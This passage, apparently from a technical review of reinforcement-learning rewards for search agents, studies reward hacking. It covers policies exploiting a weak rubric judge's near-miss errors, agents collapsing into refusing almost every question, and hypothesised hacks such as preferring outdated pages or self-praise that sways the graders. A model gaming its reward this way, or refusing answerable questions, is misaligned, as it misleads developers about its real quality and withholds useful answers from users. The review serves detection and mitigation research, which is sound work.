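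Policies can also learn stylistic habits that the reward does not directly encourage. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Their prompt required the model to reason inside special markers whenever it received new information, and the reward depended only on an exact match with the reference answer. In one run, the model wrote more and more of these markers before training collapsed. Over the last ten steps before the collapse, the number of markers correlated with the reward at 0.43, compared with −0.05 in a stable run. Xu and colleagues suggest that training credited the markers with the success of rollouts that happened to contain them. Ten steps are weak evidence for that, but a prompt without the markers made training steadier and raised a seven-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 40.3%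 to 42.2%.

### Word overlap against exact match

Scoring short answers by F1 rewards an uncertain agent for hedging. Suppose an agent has narrowed a question down to two surnames that seem equally likely. If it names one, its expected F1 score is 0.5. If it names both, it scores 0.67 for certain, because one of its two words is right and the reference answer is fully covered. Under exact match, naming both scores 0.

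Xu and colleagues compared F1 and exact-match rewards in otherwise identical runs. During the first 250 steps, answers averaged 2.85 units in length under F1 and 2.42 under exact match. The longer answers under F1 fit a mild tendency to hedge or pad, although the paper doesn't count hedged answers. The table gives each reward's average score over seven question sets and includes a third reward with added penalties.

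| Training reward | 7B model, exact match | 7B model, F1 | 3B model, exact match | 3B model, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 39.1 | 47.1 | 28.8 | 35.0 |
| Exact match | 42.2 | 49.6 | 29.7 | 35.2 |
| F1 with penalties | 42.9 | 52.5 | 32.1 | 40.0 |

Training on F1 gave a lower F1 score than training on exact match, clearly so for the larger model. This was mostly because training collapsed and the agent stopped answering. The score fell sharply as the share of rollouts that gave any answer dropped, while accuracy on the answered questions stayed about the same.

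Xu and colleagues attribute this to missing and wrong answers both earning zero, which lets the policy avoid the effort of reasoning without losing reward. This explanation can only be partial, because the reward formula doesn't penalise effort and an agent that answers will sometimes be right. A more cautious reading is that the reward doesn't reinforce answering on questions the agent nearly always gets wrong. Either way, the behaviour lowered the measured reward, so it was a training failure rather than reward hacking in the strict sense.

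Their repair subtracts 0.1 from the reward if the rollout contains no search and another 0.1 if it contains no answer. With these penalties, the collapse disappeared and the agents had the best averages in the table. Both penalties were added at once, so the scores can't be used to tell which one helped. The exact-match agent had neither, so some of the final lead may come from the penalties rather than from F1. The search penalty also brings back the incentive to search needlessly, since one pointless query is enough to avoid it.

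### Paying an agent to say it doesn't know

A penalty for missing answers gives a wrong guess a higher reward (0) than no answer (−0.1). Someone relying on the agent is usually better off with no answer than a wrong one. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tried to teach an agent this preference in *To Answer or to Abstain*. Their agent, also built on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with Wikipedia search, earned 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed reward $r$ for stating that it lacked enough information.

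When reinforcement learning began without an imitation step, a refusal reward of just 0.05 led the agent to refuse 99.9% of questions and answer none correctly. With no refusal reward, the same setup reached 49.3% accuracy.

Refusing can spread even when answering has the higher average reward, which it does as long as the agent is right more than one time in twenty. If seven rollouts in a group answer wrongly and one refuses, the refusal gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would get, however small the refusal reward $r$ is. If one of the seven had been right, the refusal's advantage would have been about −0.25. Refusing therefore spreads through the questions on which every attempt to answer fails, and an untrained agent has many of those. As it spreads, the agent makes fewer attempts and so gets fewer correct answers to counteract the trend. Once all eight rollouts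 refuse, every advantage is zero, so the rewards no longer move the policy back toward answering.

An agent first trained on 5,000 worked examples succeeded often enough to avoid the collapse, but it still lost a good deal of accuracy by being cautious. In the table below, the last row for each starting point shows the method Zhang and colleagues propose.

| Starting point | Refusal reward | Correct | Refused | Correct when it answered |
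|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0 | 49.3% | 1.7% | 50.0% |
| No examples | 0.05 | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| No examples | Set per question | 45.9% | 24.6% | 59.1% |
| Worked examples | 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Worked examples | 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| Worked examples | 0.8 | 42.6% | 44.1% | 74.7% |
| Worked examples | Set per question | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |

The method starts by estimating $p$, the chance that a version of the model trained without refusals answers a given question correctly. The base reward for refusing that question is then

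$$r = 1 - \max(p,\,0.05)^{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is a setting between 0 and 1 that makes the agent bolder as it falls. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the value used in the table, refusing earns 0.45 on the hardest questions, 0.13 on a question the model gets right half the time and 0.02 on one it gets right nine times in ten. Answering pays if the true chance of success is above about 25%.

A refusal reward of 0.45 is nine times the amount that made the simpler agent collapse, so something else must prevent collapse here, probably the second part of the method. That part compares the share of refusals in each training batch with the share expected from the estimates of $p$. If the agent refuses too often, the software lowers the reward for refusing, down to −1 when every rollout refuses.

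The collapse at 0.05 is an observed hack, since the runs differ only in the refusal reward. When refusals earned nothing, Zhang and colleagues' agents hardly ever refused, so equal scores for wrong and missing answers don't always lead to avoidance, although Xu and colleagues' result might suggest they do. However, the two setups use different algorithms and score answers differently, and a rollout that never answers isn't quite the same as an explicit refusal.

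An agent writing a long report rarely faces such an all-or-nothing choice. It can fill several pages without settling the question and may still earn most of the rubric's points.

### Criteria that a weak judge wrongly accepts

The most detailed measurements of rubric hacking come from models that answer medical and science questions without searching. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) examined how much of a rising rubric score reflects real improvement. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. A single judge supplied the reward. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) later applied the same rubrics to the same answers. Since only the judge changed, any difference between the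 two scores came from the training judge's disagreements with the panel, which were presumably the training judge's mistakes.

They repeated the training with two judges. The weak one, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria before any training. The strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92.1% in both subjects but cost much more to run.

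Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had just started to receive credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. They call this share the exploitation rate.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

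The levels in this table need careful interpretation because a judge that makes random mistakes will give some false new credit even if the policy never changes. The share of false credit can also rise simply because the policy has run out of real improvements to make. The reward curves are better evidence of hacking. Under GPT-4o-mini, the training reward kept rising after the panel's reward had levelled off, so false credit was accumulating and not just fluctuating. Medical runs with 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies showed much the same pattern.

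Results on HealthBench, a separate test made up of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, support this. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the last checkpoint.

Mahmoud and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 explain why each of 53,447 false credits occurred, and grouped the explanations into three kinds. The examples below are invented and use the criterion "says that the drug can damage the liver and recommends a blood test every three months".

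| Kind of error | Share | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound criterion counts as the whole | 36.0% | Mentions liver damage but no blood test |
| Something unstated counts as stated | 34.6% | "Your doctor will keep an eye on your liver" |
| A related point counts as the required one | 29.4% | Discusses side effects and recommends a kidney test |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The policy wrote more answers that nearly met the criteria, which the judge marked as meeting them, rather than finding an unusual exploit.

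Few developers can run three frontier models at every checkpoint, so the paper also offers a check that needs only the policy. The policy writes ten answers to each question with the rubric in its prompt. The check then measures how much less probable those answers are under the policy when the rubric is removed. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to write without the rubric as it would with it. In the weak-judge runs, the difference stopped shrinking or began to grow again in the middle of training. In every run, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward, whereas the training reward peaked only at or near the end. A developer could therefore use the check to decide when to stop training.

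### A correct judge with an incomplete rubric

Even with a perfect judge, the policy can neglect whatever the rubric omits. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel of three models compare pairs of answers from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without. For the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it.

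On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Overall quality fell in all four runs, though much less with the strong judge than with the weak one. The drop was smallest in the science run with the strong judge, where the trained model won only 37.6% of the comparisons made without a rubric.

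The make-up of the rubrics may help explain this. In a sample of 500 questions, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that an answer meets by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to criteria that require claims to be correct or forbid something. Listing every way an answer might mislead or ramble is much harder than listing what it should mention. During training, the share of "presence" criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and prohibition criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that these are correlations, and they did not test whether training on rebalanced rubrics would remove the problem.

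The preference for the untrained model also rests on the judgment of language models. The panel agreed with human experts on single criteria about as well as experts agree with each other, but it may not agree with them as well on overall preferences.

Deep-research agents should be at least as exposed to this kind of hacking, because their reports are long and nobody can list in advance everything such a report might get wrong. DR Tulu's starting rubrics also focus on what a report should include, since the prompt that generates them calls for "ingredients" that a good answer must contain, at least five of them critical. All four long-report benchmarks on which DR Tulu improved also use rubrics, so they could miss the same errors. Scores on one of them, HealthBench, kept rising during the medical run, even though the panel liked that run's answers less when it judged them without a rubric.

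Some of DR Tulu's other results are reassuring. On DeepResearchBench, a general test of research reports, reinforcement learning raised its scores for comprehensiveness by 7.9 points, depth by 9.2 and readability by 2.9. Its average on three sets of short questions with reference answers rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, although it had trained only on long reports. A policy that had only learned to add plausible material should not have improved on those questions. These results do not replace a comparison without a rubric, which would take little compute to run on the published model.

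### Rubrics that change during training

Shao and colleagues designed DR Tulu's evolving rubrics to catch faults that nobody had foreseen. Before training, the software searches the web or a collection of papers with the question itself and gives the results to a language model, which writes the initial criteria. These stay in force throughout. (For the 4,000 questions that came with rubrics, the software uses those instead.)

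At each training step, a rubric-writing model receives the question, all eight rollouts with their search results, and the existing criteria. It compares the rollouts and proposes one to five new criteria, or none if the existing ones are good enough. Positive criteria describe strengths or relevant findings missing from the rubric, while negative criteria describe clear faults, such as presenting a correlation as a cause. The judge then scores the eight rollouts on the old and new criteria, and the policy learns from these scores.

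After scoring, the software deletes any evolving criterion on which all eight rollouts got the same mark, ranks the rest by the standard deviation of the rollouts' marks and keeps the top five. For example, if four of eight reports on solar power give the current efficiency of commercial panels, a criterion for that figure has a standard deviation of 0.5 and ranks high. If one report presents a forecast as a measurement, a criterion that penalises this has a standard deviation of 0.33 and ranks lower. If all eight mention falling prices, a criterion for that has a standard deviation of zero and is deleted.

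This reduces the number of judge calls and concentrates on criteria that can affect the update. However, a new hack that appears in only one of eight rollouts produces a lower-ranked criterion than a fault that splits the group evenly, so its criterion may be dropped. If all eight rollouts share a hack, the rubric writer is instructed to ignore it because it doesn't distinguish the responses, and the software would delete any criterion written for it. The best time to catch a hack is after it has spread to several rollouts but before it reaches all eight, and the system gets only about fifteen chances per question because training passed through the question set 14.5 times.

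Searching before writing criteria makes them more specific. In an analysis by a language model with web access, 56% of the initial criteria and 52% of the evolving ones stated a definite fact that a report should contain, compared with 22% of criteria written without search. A passing mention or an invented name can easily satisfy a vague criterion such as "discusses benchmarks". A specific criterion gives the judge a fact to check, though that fact can be wrong or go out of date.

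### How much better the rubrics made the agent

To compare kinds of fixed rubric, Shao and colleagues trained from an early fine-tuned model for 500 steps, using only questions about scientific literature.

| Rubric | SQAv2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 | 54.7 |
| One general rubric for all questions | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 | 54.8 |
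| Per question, written without search | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 | 55.6 |
| Per question, written after a search | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 | 56.7 |

The paper describes the general rubric as worse than no reinforcement learning. This is true on three of the four benchmarks, but the rubric's average score is 0.1 points higher because of SQAv2, where every version gained at least seven points.

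Some of that gain may come from the separate citation reward rather than the rubrics, because SQAv2 also scores citations and that reward was apparently on throughout these short runs. Over the other three benchmarks, the starting model averages 48.5, the search-based version 48.0, and the other two a little over 46. On this evidence, search-based rubrics did less harm outside SQAv2 than the alternatives, but 500 steps with any fixed rubric brought no improvement there. The narrow set of training questions may be the reason. The full run, which used more varied questions and eight times as many steps, did much better.

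Adding evolving criteria to the search-based ones raised the average score by up to two points over 2,500 steps, and the lead grew during training. This could be because fixed rubrics become less effective as the policy adapts to them, or because evolving criteria teach the policy more facts and standards, which is the benefit that Shao and colleagues emphasise. The comparison measured report quality but not how often either policy exploited its rubric.

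The only direct count of a bad behavior comes from the side experiment in which Qwen3-8B sometimes answered a request for a survey paper with Python code. The program printed in the paper loads a file of survey responses and looks for similar ones, as if the user had asked for a questionnaire. The fixed rubric did nothing to discourage this. In the run with evolving rubrics, the rubric writer added negative criteria for the irrelevant code, and responses with code became less common. This clearly shows that the mechanism can work, but the fixed rubric was deliberately minimal, and a program is obviously not a survey paper. A subtly misread source would be much harder for the rubric writer to detect.

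The judge's quality mattered less than Mahmoud and colleagues' results might suggest. When Shao and colleagues replaced both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the model the agent started from, the average after 1,000 steps was 58.3 instead of 59.6. Before reinforcement learning, it was 53.9. The paper doesn't rescore the training reports with a stronger judge, so it's unknown whether the weaker one also gave more false credit.

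### The highest training reward and much worse reports

One DR Tulu run started reinforcement learning from the fine-tuned model, and another started directly from Qwen3-8B. The run without fine-tuning earned a higher training reward and made many more tool calls, but it did far worse on the outside benchmarks.

Shao and colleagues offer several explanations, and only one is that the policy exploited the training judge's particular preferences. The benchmarks' rubrics also include criteria that the training rubrics rarely covered, which would lower a policy's benchmark scores even if it had not hacked the reward. Finally, a weaker starting model may produce groups in which all eight reports are poor. If the reports don't really differ in quality, the judge may reward superficial features, which training would reinforce.

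The totals aren't strictly comparable either, because each run's evolving criteria came from its own rollouts. A fair comparison would use only the initial criteria, which both runs share.

Mahmoud and colleagues' method could distinguish most of these possibilities by having a stronger panel score saved reports from both runs on those shared criteria. If the lead of the run without fine-tuning disappeared, that run's higher reward came largely from the judge's mistakes. If the lead remained, the judge was right and the criteria must have been a poor guide to what the benchmarks measure. Shao and colleagues found that higher reward usually went with better outside scores within a single run, or between runs from the same starting model.

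### Whether the policy can shape its own grading

One objection to drawing criteria from the policy's own rollouts is that the policy then helps set the standard by which it is graded. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models, call such criteria behaviour-grounded and note that their validity depends on external observation or verification.

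GRPO gives the policy an incentive to suit the grader. If one rollout has a distinctive feature that the rubric writer treats as a strength, the new criterion immediately raises that rollout's score above the other seven, and the update makes the feature more likely. The feature might be a better source, but it might also be an impressive-looking table, or a confident false figure from a bad page, which the other rollouts would then lose points for omitting. The rubric writer reads everything the policy wrote, including its reasoning, so the policy could also learn to praise its own work in ways that sway the criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues mention earlier work in which models wrote long self-evaluations that fooled rubric judges.

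Missing criteria are harder to notice. If none of the eight rollouts consults a primary source, comparing them won't reveal that any should have.

DR Tulu has some protection against such reports. The initial criteria don't depend on the policy and stay in the rubric permanently, while at most five evolving criteria per question survive from one visit to the next. The rubric writer also sees the search results of all eight rollouts, so it can detect when one contradicts the others. In the analysis of specificity, the evolving criteria that stated a fact got a perfect score for accuracy. That score is limited evidence, because the checking model was told not to lower it for claims it could neither confirm nor refute, and those are the claims an agent could most easily slip in.

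The objection describes a possible failure that the published evidence does not show. A developer could test for it by writing criteria from another model's rollouts on the same questions and using them to score DR Tulu's successive checkpoints. If the policy improved much less under these criteria than under those written from its own rollouts, it had probably been shaping the criteria used to grade it.

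### Attacking the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, avoid the problem by finishing the rubric before the policy sees it. Their system, RubricArmor, starts with criteria a language model has written for a question. An attacker model then tries to write a bad answer that gets full marks. In one of the paper's examples, the rubric checks only the name of France's capital, so an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia passes.

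An attack succeeds if the judge awards full marks and a separate model confirms that the answer has a serious defect. A repair model then rewrites the rubric. The system accepts the new version only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer model finds that the criteria catch the defect without damaging the rest. The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three in a row produce no accepted change.

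Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired answers, checking whether the better answer in each pair got the higher score. RubricArmor's rubrics were right 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one go and 74.0% for the best rival method. A version that wrote ordinary sample answers, instead of answers meant to cheat the rubric, reached 72.8%, so most of the gain over rubrics written in one go came from the attempts to cheat. In reinforcement learning with three policy models, RubricArmor gave the best results in 13 of 15 settings.

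The test sets cover chat, general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and safety, but not research with sources. The loop has no search step, so the attacker and the repair model must rely on what they learned in training or on the question's context. The loop could cover a report that confuses forecasts with measurements, but probably not one that misreads a particular table. The attacker also looks for answers that get full marks, whereas a policy in training benefits from any easy gain in score, even from 0.5 to 0.6. A judge still applies the finished rubric, so the policy can exploit partial matches in the way Mahmoud and colleagues measured.

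*Rubric Dropout* (2026) keeps the criteria unchanged but leaves some of them out of the reward, which limits how often any single criterion can influence the updates. The idea comes from neuron dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a neural network during training so that the network can't depend on any one of them. The paper's own comparison favours rubric dropout over POW3R, another method for training on rubrics.

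Suppose that each criterion has a 30% chance of being hidden, that all eight rollouts share the same selection, and that a policy has found an easy way to satisfy one of the ten criteria. The trick earns nothing in 30% of updates, so the other criteria have more influence on the policy. If the trick is the only difference between the rollouts in the remaining 70%, GRPO still gives it a full-sized advantage each time, and the policy learns it, but more slowly.

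RubricArmor can add a missing criterion, which dropout can't do. Dropout needs no extra models and works with any rubric, including one that changes during training, so a developer could use both. Neither does much about a judge that accepts near misses on every criterion, because hiding some criteria leaves the same weakness in the others. A better judge addresses this more directly, and in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs it kept the exploitation rate from rising.

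## Rewards that go wrong because web pages and search results change

A reward that is sound when a developer designs it can go wrong later because the web changes while the agent trains on it. Three kinds of change matter, and each affects a different part of the reward.

| What changes | Example | What it disturbs |
|---|---|---|
| The search results | Google lists different pages about solar panels than it did yesterday | The evidence a rollout can find, so its score depends partly on luck |
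| A page | A shop raises a price, or a newspaper deletes an article | Any check that compares a citation with the live page |
| The true answer | India overtakes China as the most populous country | The comparison with a stored reference answer, and any rubric criterion that states the old fact |

Changes in search results mostly add noise. An outdated reference answer is more serious because it rewards the same wrong answer every time.

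### Different results for the same query

Shao and colleagues measured how much Google's results vary by sending 100 queries twice, either almost simultaneously or about a week apart. The table gives the average number of results that appeared in both lists, and how many of those had the same rank.

| Results compared | Shared, short interval | Shared, one week | Same rank, short interval | Same rank, one week |
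|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Top 3 | 2.53 | 2.04 | 2.35 | 1.71 |
| Top 5 | 4.20 | 3.34 | 3.48 | 2.22 |
| Top 10 | 7.67 | 6.01 | 5.64 | 2.93 |

After a week, about four of the top ten results had changed. More than half of that variation also appeared between two almost simultaneous requests, so that part has little to do with new pages appearing. Some differences may also be trivial. In a printed example about the spy and novelist E. Howard Hunt, both lists include the same Amazon author page under different URLs.

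Differences in search results can distort the policy update. Two rollouts may send the same query, but only one may receive the page with the answer. GRPO then credits everything the lucky rollout wrote. A cache prevents this when the queries are identical. *DeepResearcher*, for example, reuses the results of any query repeated within a set period, such as seven days. The cache doesn't help when rollouts word their queries differently, and it can keep new pages from the agent until the period ends.

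Shao and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1 twice with live search on 300 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, and its final answers differed on 29.3% of them. Some of those differences may come from randomness in the model's own output, so the figure is an upper limit on the effect of changing search results. Replaying the same search results in both runs would separate the two causes.

*LiteResearcher* (2026) calls the noise and instability of the real web the primary bottleneck in training research agents with live search. DR Tulu's training run is evidence that a policy can improve despite a good deal of both.

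### Training through a search failure

When the DR Tulu team ran out of Google search credits soon after step 1,000, the reward fell, the outputs became shorter, and the model made more tool calls because it retried the failed ones. Credits ran out a few more times during the run, but the model generally kept improving and did much better on the benchmarks at step 1,900 than at step 1,000.

A search outage is harmful if it changes which rollouts score best. When no search works, a confident report written from memory may score higher than one that admits it found nothing, and the update would then favour writing from memory. If the outage only takes 0.2 off all eight scores in a group, it does no harm, because GRPO subtracts the group's average and every advantage stays the same.

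The accident is weak evidence about how much failure a policy can tolerate. There was no parallel run without the outage, and the paper doesn't report how many steps the outage lasted. The team eventually restored the search tool, so much of the improvement by step 1,900 may have come from training with working search. The paper-search tool also used a different service, so some rollouts could probably still find evidence during the outage. The result is better evidence that training can recover from an outage than that it can work without search.

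### Pages that change or disappear

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) measured how quickly changes to web pages affect a score. The benchmark has 77 everyday tasks, such as choosing a product or planning a trip, and its judge compares an agent's claims with the live version of each page the agent cites. When the judge scored the same saved outputs three times, the average score fell from 68.98% at first to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30.

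The fall probably happened because prices, availability and other details on the cited pages had changed. The outputs were identical each time, so the agents' behaviour can't explain it. A stricter judge is also unlikely to be the cause, because three agents that repeated the tasks 30 days later, and whose outputs were judged promptly, showed no systematic decline. A report on a subject that changes less, such as a museum's history, should lose support more slowly.

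During training, the software can score a rollout soon after the agent finishes it, which leaves little time for pages to change. The problem is larger when a developer evaluates saved reports later. If the developer checks reports from the beginning and end of a 70-day run against the live web on the last day, more of the pages cited in the early reports will have stopped supporting their claims. The policy will then seem to have improved its citations more than it did.

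Web pages also go offline. The archive checks by Rao and colleagues imply that about 6.6% of the links from OpenAI's deep-research agent and 5.2% of those from Gemini's led to real pages that had gone offline. In their larger test, 8.22% of 168,021 links didn't work, including links the models had probably made up.

Missing pages can't explain most of the differences between agents. Onweller and colleagues found one failed link out of 2,159 for GPT-5.4, but a failure rate of 19.2% for Llama 4 Maverick. If missing pages caused most of the failures, the two rates should be more similar. Paywalls, blocks on automated visitors and slow connections also cause failures, so a page may work for a reader but not for the software that checks it.

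A reward that treats every failed request as a bad citation would penalise an agent for citing a subscription journal. The agent could get more reward by citing sites that allow automated access, even if they are worse sources. This hack is only a prediction. *EverydayBench* avoids the incentive by marking a claim as unverified, not false, when its source is inaccessible.

People can also change pages to mislead agents. *EchoSpec* (2026) reports that search agents trained with reinforcement learning follow false claims repeated in several paraphrased passages.

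### When the reference answer is out of date

Saving a page doesn't help when the fact itself changes. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "What is the most populated country in the world?" A dataset released in 2023 stores the answer "China", but the correct answer is now India.

Suppose a training set contains this question. Seven rollouts in a group of eight read recent pages, answer "India" and get a reward of 0. The eighth quotes an old page, answers "China" and gets a reward of 1. As with the quiz page on the museum fire, its advantage is about +2.65 and each of the others gets about −0.38, so the update favours the search that found the old page over the ones that found recent pages.

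*DR-Arena* (2026) raises the same objection to benchmarks with fixed answers, which penalise agents for finding fresh evidence. In training, this penalty changes the agent's policy, not just its score.

Random errors, by contrast, push the policy in no consistent direction over many questions. Suppose all eight rollouts answer correctly and the judge rejects one at random. That rollout gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38, but next time the judge rejects a different one.

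Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of unreliable reward checks, describe the effect of random errors with the quantity

$$J = 1-\rho^{+}-\rho^{-}$$

where $\rho^{+}$ is the chance that the check accepts a wrong answer and $\rho^{-}$ the chance that it rejects a right one. Errors shrink the learning signal roughly by the factor $J$. If both error rates are 10%, $J$ is 0.8 and the policy mostly just learns more slowly. If $J$ is negative, the reward pushes the policy in the wrong direction. On the population question, the check always rejects "India" and always accepts "China". If those are the only two answers the agent gives, $J$ is −1.

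A model can still learn the right behavior overall from a training set that contains many such questions. In one experiment covered by the survey, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, and a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model still scored 72.02% on a test, compared with 75.85% without the errors. Other models tolerate fewer errors. For example, a Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed.

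Much smaller flaws can do severe damage if the policy can exploit them at will. In another experiment, on arithmetic, the check wrongly accepted responses containing the trigger "python", and the model's real accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. A trigger that worked only half the time did no such damage, because it didn't bring enough reward for the policy to learn it. Most of the survey's evidence comes from mathematics and code, so the numbers may not carry over to search agents.

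### Could a policy learn to prefer old pages?

If a policy has to learn each outdated answer separately, the damage will probably be limited to those questions. The risk is greater if one habit earns the reward on many of them, and relying on old pages could be such a habit. The agent can recognise many old pages by their dates and can put a year in its query to find them. DR Tulu's paper-search tool can also restrict results to a range of years.

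Favouring old pages would also lose the agent little reward on questions with stable answers, where an old page is often as good as a new one. If the reference answers all date from 2019, the agent gets no reward for finding something that changed in 2024. Very old pages could still lose reward, since a page from 2005 may disagree with a reference from 2019. The agent would earn the most reward by favouring pages from about the same time as the reference answers.

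The incentive is weaker if only a small share of references are outdated or if the search engine ranks old pages low. If all eight rollouts find recent pages and answer "India", they all earn 0 and the question has no effect on the policy.

One result in *When Benchmarks Age* suggests that models readily follow outdated text even without this kind of training. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B time-sensitive questions from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that come with passages of text. Without the passages, the model's answers agreed with current facts more often than with BoolQ's old reference answers, by 2.67 percentage points. With the passages, they agreed with the old answers more often, by 12.22 points.

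That experiment doesn't show that a reward can strengthen the tendency, so a learned preference for old pages is an anticipated hack. A developer could test for it by training two copies of a model on the same questions, one with the original references and one with corrected ones. If only the first copy came to cite older pages as its reward rose, the outdated references would be the likely cause.

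### How many training references are out of date

The size of the problem depends on the age and subject of the questions. DeepResearcher, published in 2025, trained on the live web with 80,000 questions, all from older datasets.

| Dataset | Released | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 10,000 |
| HotpotQA | 2018 | 30,000 |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10,000 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 2020 | 30,000 |

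The Proof-of-Use agent also trained on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. DR Tulu used HotpotQA questions only for its worked examples, but outdated reference answers could affect those too, because the developers' check on short answers would remove an example with the current answer and keep one with the old answer.

Jiang and colleagues checked two of these datasets for outdated answers in July 2025. They used a language model to pick out the time-sensitive questions and a search system to look up the current answers. In TriviaQA, 2.22% of questions were time-sensitive and 37.05% of those had an outdated reference answer, which is about 0.8% of the whole set. In Natural Questions, the figures were 10.19% and 24.19%, or about 2.5% of the set.

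These rates are rough. Human checkers found the search system's answers accurate in 89.52% of 105 cases, so some of the reference answers it contradicted were probably still correct. The outdated rates for Natural Questions (24.19%) and BoolQ (63.78%) may also be copying errors, since they match the accuracies another table in the paper gives for Qwen2.5-14B on the same datasets.

Another result suggests that more than 24.19% of the references for time-sensitive questions in Natural Questions are outdated. On 24.06% of these questions, GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer but was marked wrong because the reference was old. If the true rate were only 24.19%, the model must have answered nearly all the questions with changed answers correctly, yet it was right on only 36.97% of the time-sensitive questions overall.

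At the published rates, about 330 of DeepResearcher's 20,000 questions from the two datasets would have outdated reference answers without filtering. Its developers used the language model DeepSeek-R1 to remove time-sensitive questions such as "Who is the current CEO of Apple?" A similar filter in Jiang and colleagues' study caught every time-sensitive question in a sample of 150. If DeepResearcher's filter missed one in ten of the outdated answers, about 33 would remain.

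Jiang and colleagues didn't measure HotpotQA or 2WikiMultihopQA, which supplied three quarters of the training questions. When a question has several steps, the step that depends on the date can be hard to notice. For example, "Where was the coach of the club that plays at this stadium born?" doesn't contain the word "current", but its answer changes when the club replaces its coach.

DeepResearcher also removed every question for which the base model gave the reference answer in any of ten attempts without search. This probably removed some questions with outdated reference answers, because a model may know the old answer from its original training. For the outdated questions that remained, the policy would usually have to find the old answer on a page to earn the reward, so the filter leaves the questions most likely to reward the use of old pages.

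### Dating questions or choosing stable ones

Relying on the training algorithm to cope with outdated references is risky. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested corrections designed for independent random errors and found no significant improvement when the errors depended on the question. A developer will probably need to fix the questions or the answers.

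One fix is to put a date in the question. The answer to "Which country had the largest population in 2020?" will always be China, so an agent that uses an old page to answer it is doing good research. *HoH* (2025) calls such questions "time-situated" and calls questions about the present "present-anchored". *VistaHop* (2026), a benchmark for searches that involve images, includes an explicit date in any question whose answer may change.

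Adding the release year of an old dataset to its questions is less reliable, because an answer may come from a page that was already out of date when the dataset appeared. The developer would still have to check the answers. People who use a research agent also often want the latest information without saying so, and an agent trained only on questions that state a year would get little practice in working out when a fact was last true.

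Keeping only questions with stable answers has the same drawback. It removes the reward for outdated answers, but also most opportunities to learn that recent evidence matters. RecencyQA, the dataset from *How often do Answers Change?* (2026), has labels for how often the answers change. A developer could use these labels to choose a better mix, removing questions whose answers change weekly and keeping some whose answers change every few years, as long as someone checks those.

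### Re-checking the references

*Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark for search agents, promises to review its tasks periodically and update or replace any seriously affected by website changes. *DR-Arena* generates both questions and answers from the live web at test time. Training could use either approach, but even newly written reference answers can become outdated during a long run. Questions about very recent events, such as those in *LiveBrowseComp*, would need the most frequent checks.

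Automatically replacing outdated reference answers can do more harm than good. Suppose 80 of 10,000 trivia questions have outdated references, and a developer replaces all 10,000 references with answers from a search system that is right 90% of the time. This would correct about 72 of the 80 but introduce nearly 1,000 new errors. It is safer to check only the time-sensitive questions and drop any where the system disagrees with the reference. This also discards some good questions, but it doesn't add wrong answers to the training set.

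Rollouts can help find outdated reference answers. If seven of eight rollouts cite recent pages and agree on an answer that contradicts the reference, a person should check that question. Agreement alone doesn't justify overwriting the reference, because all seven could be repeating the same mistake.

### Saving pages and updating rubrics

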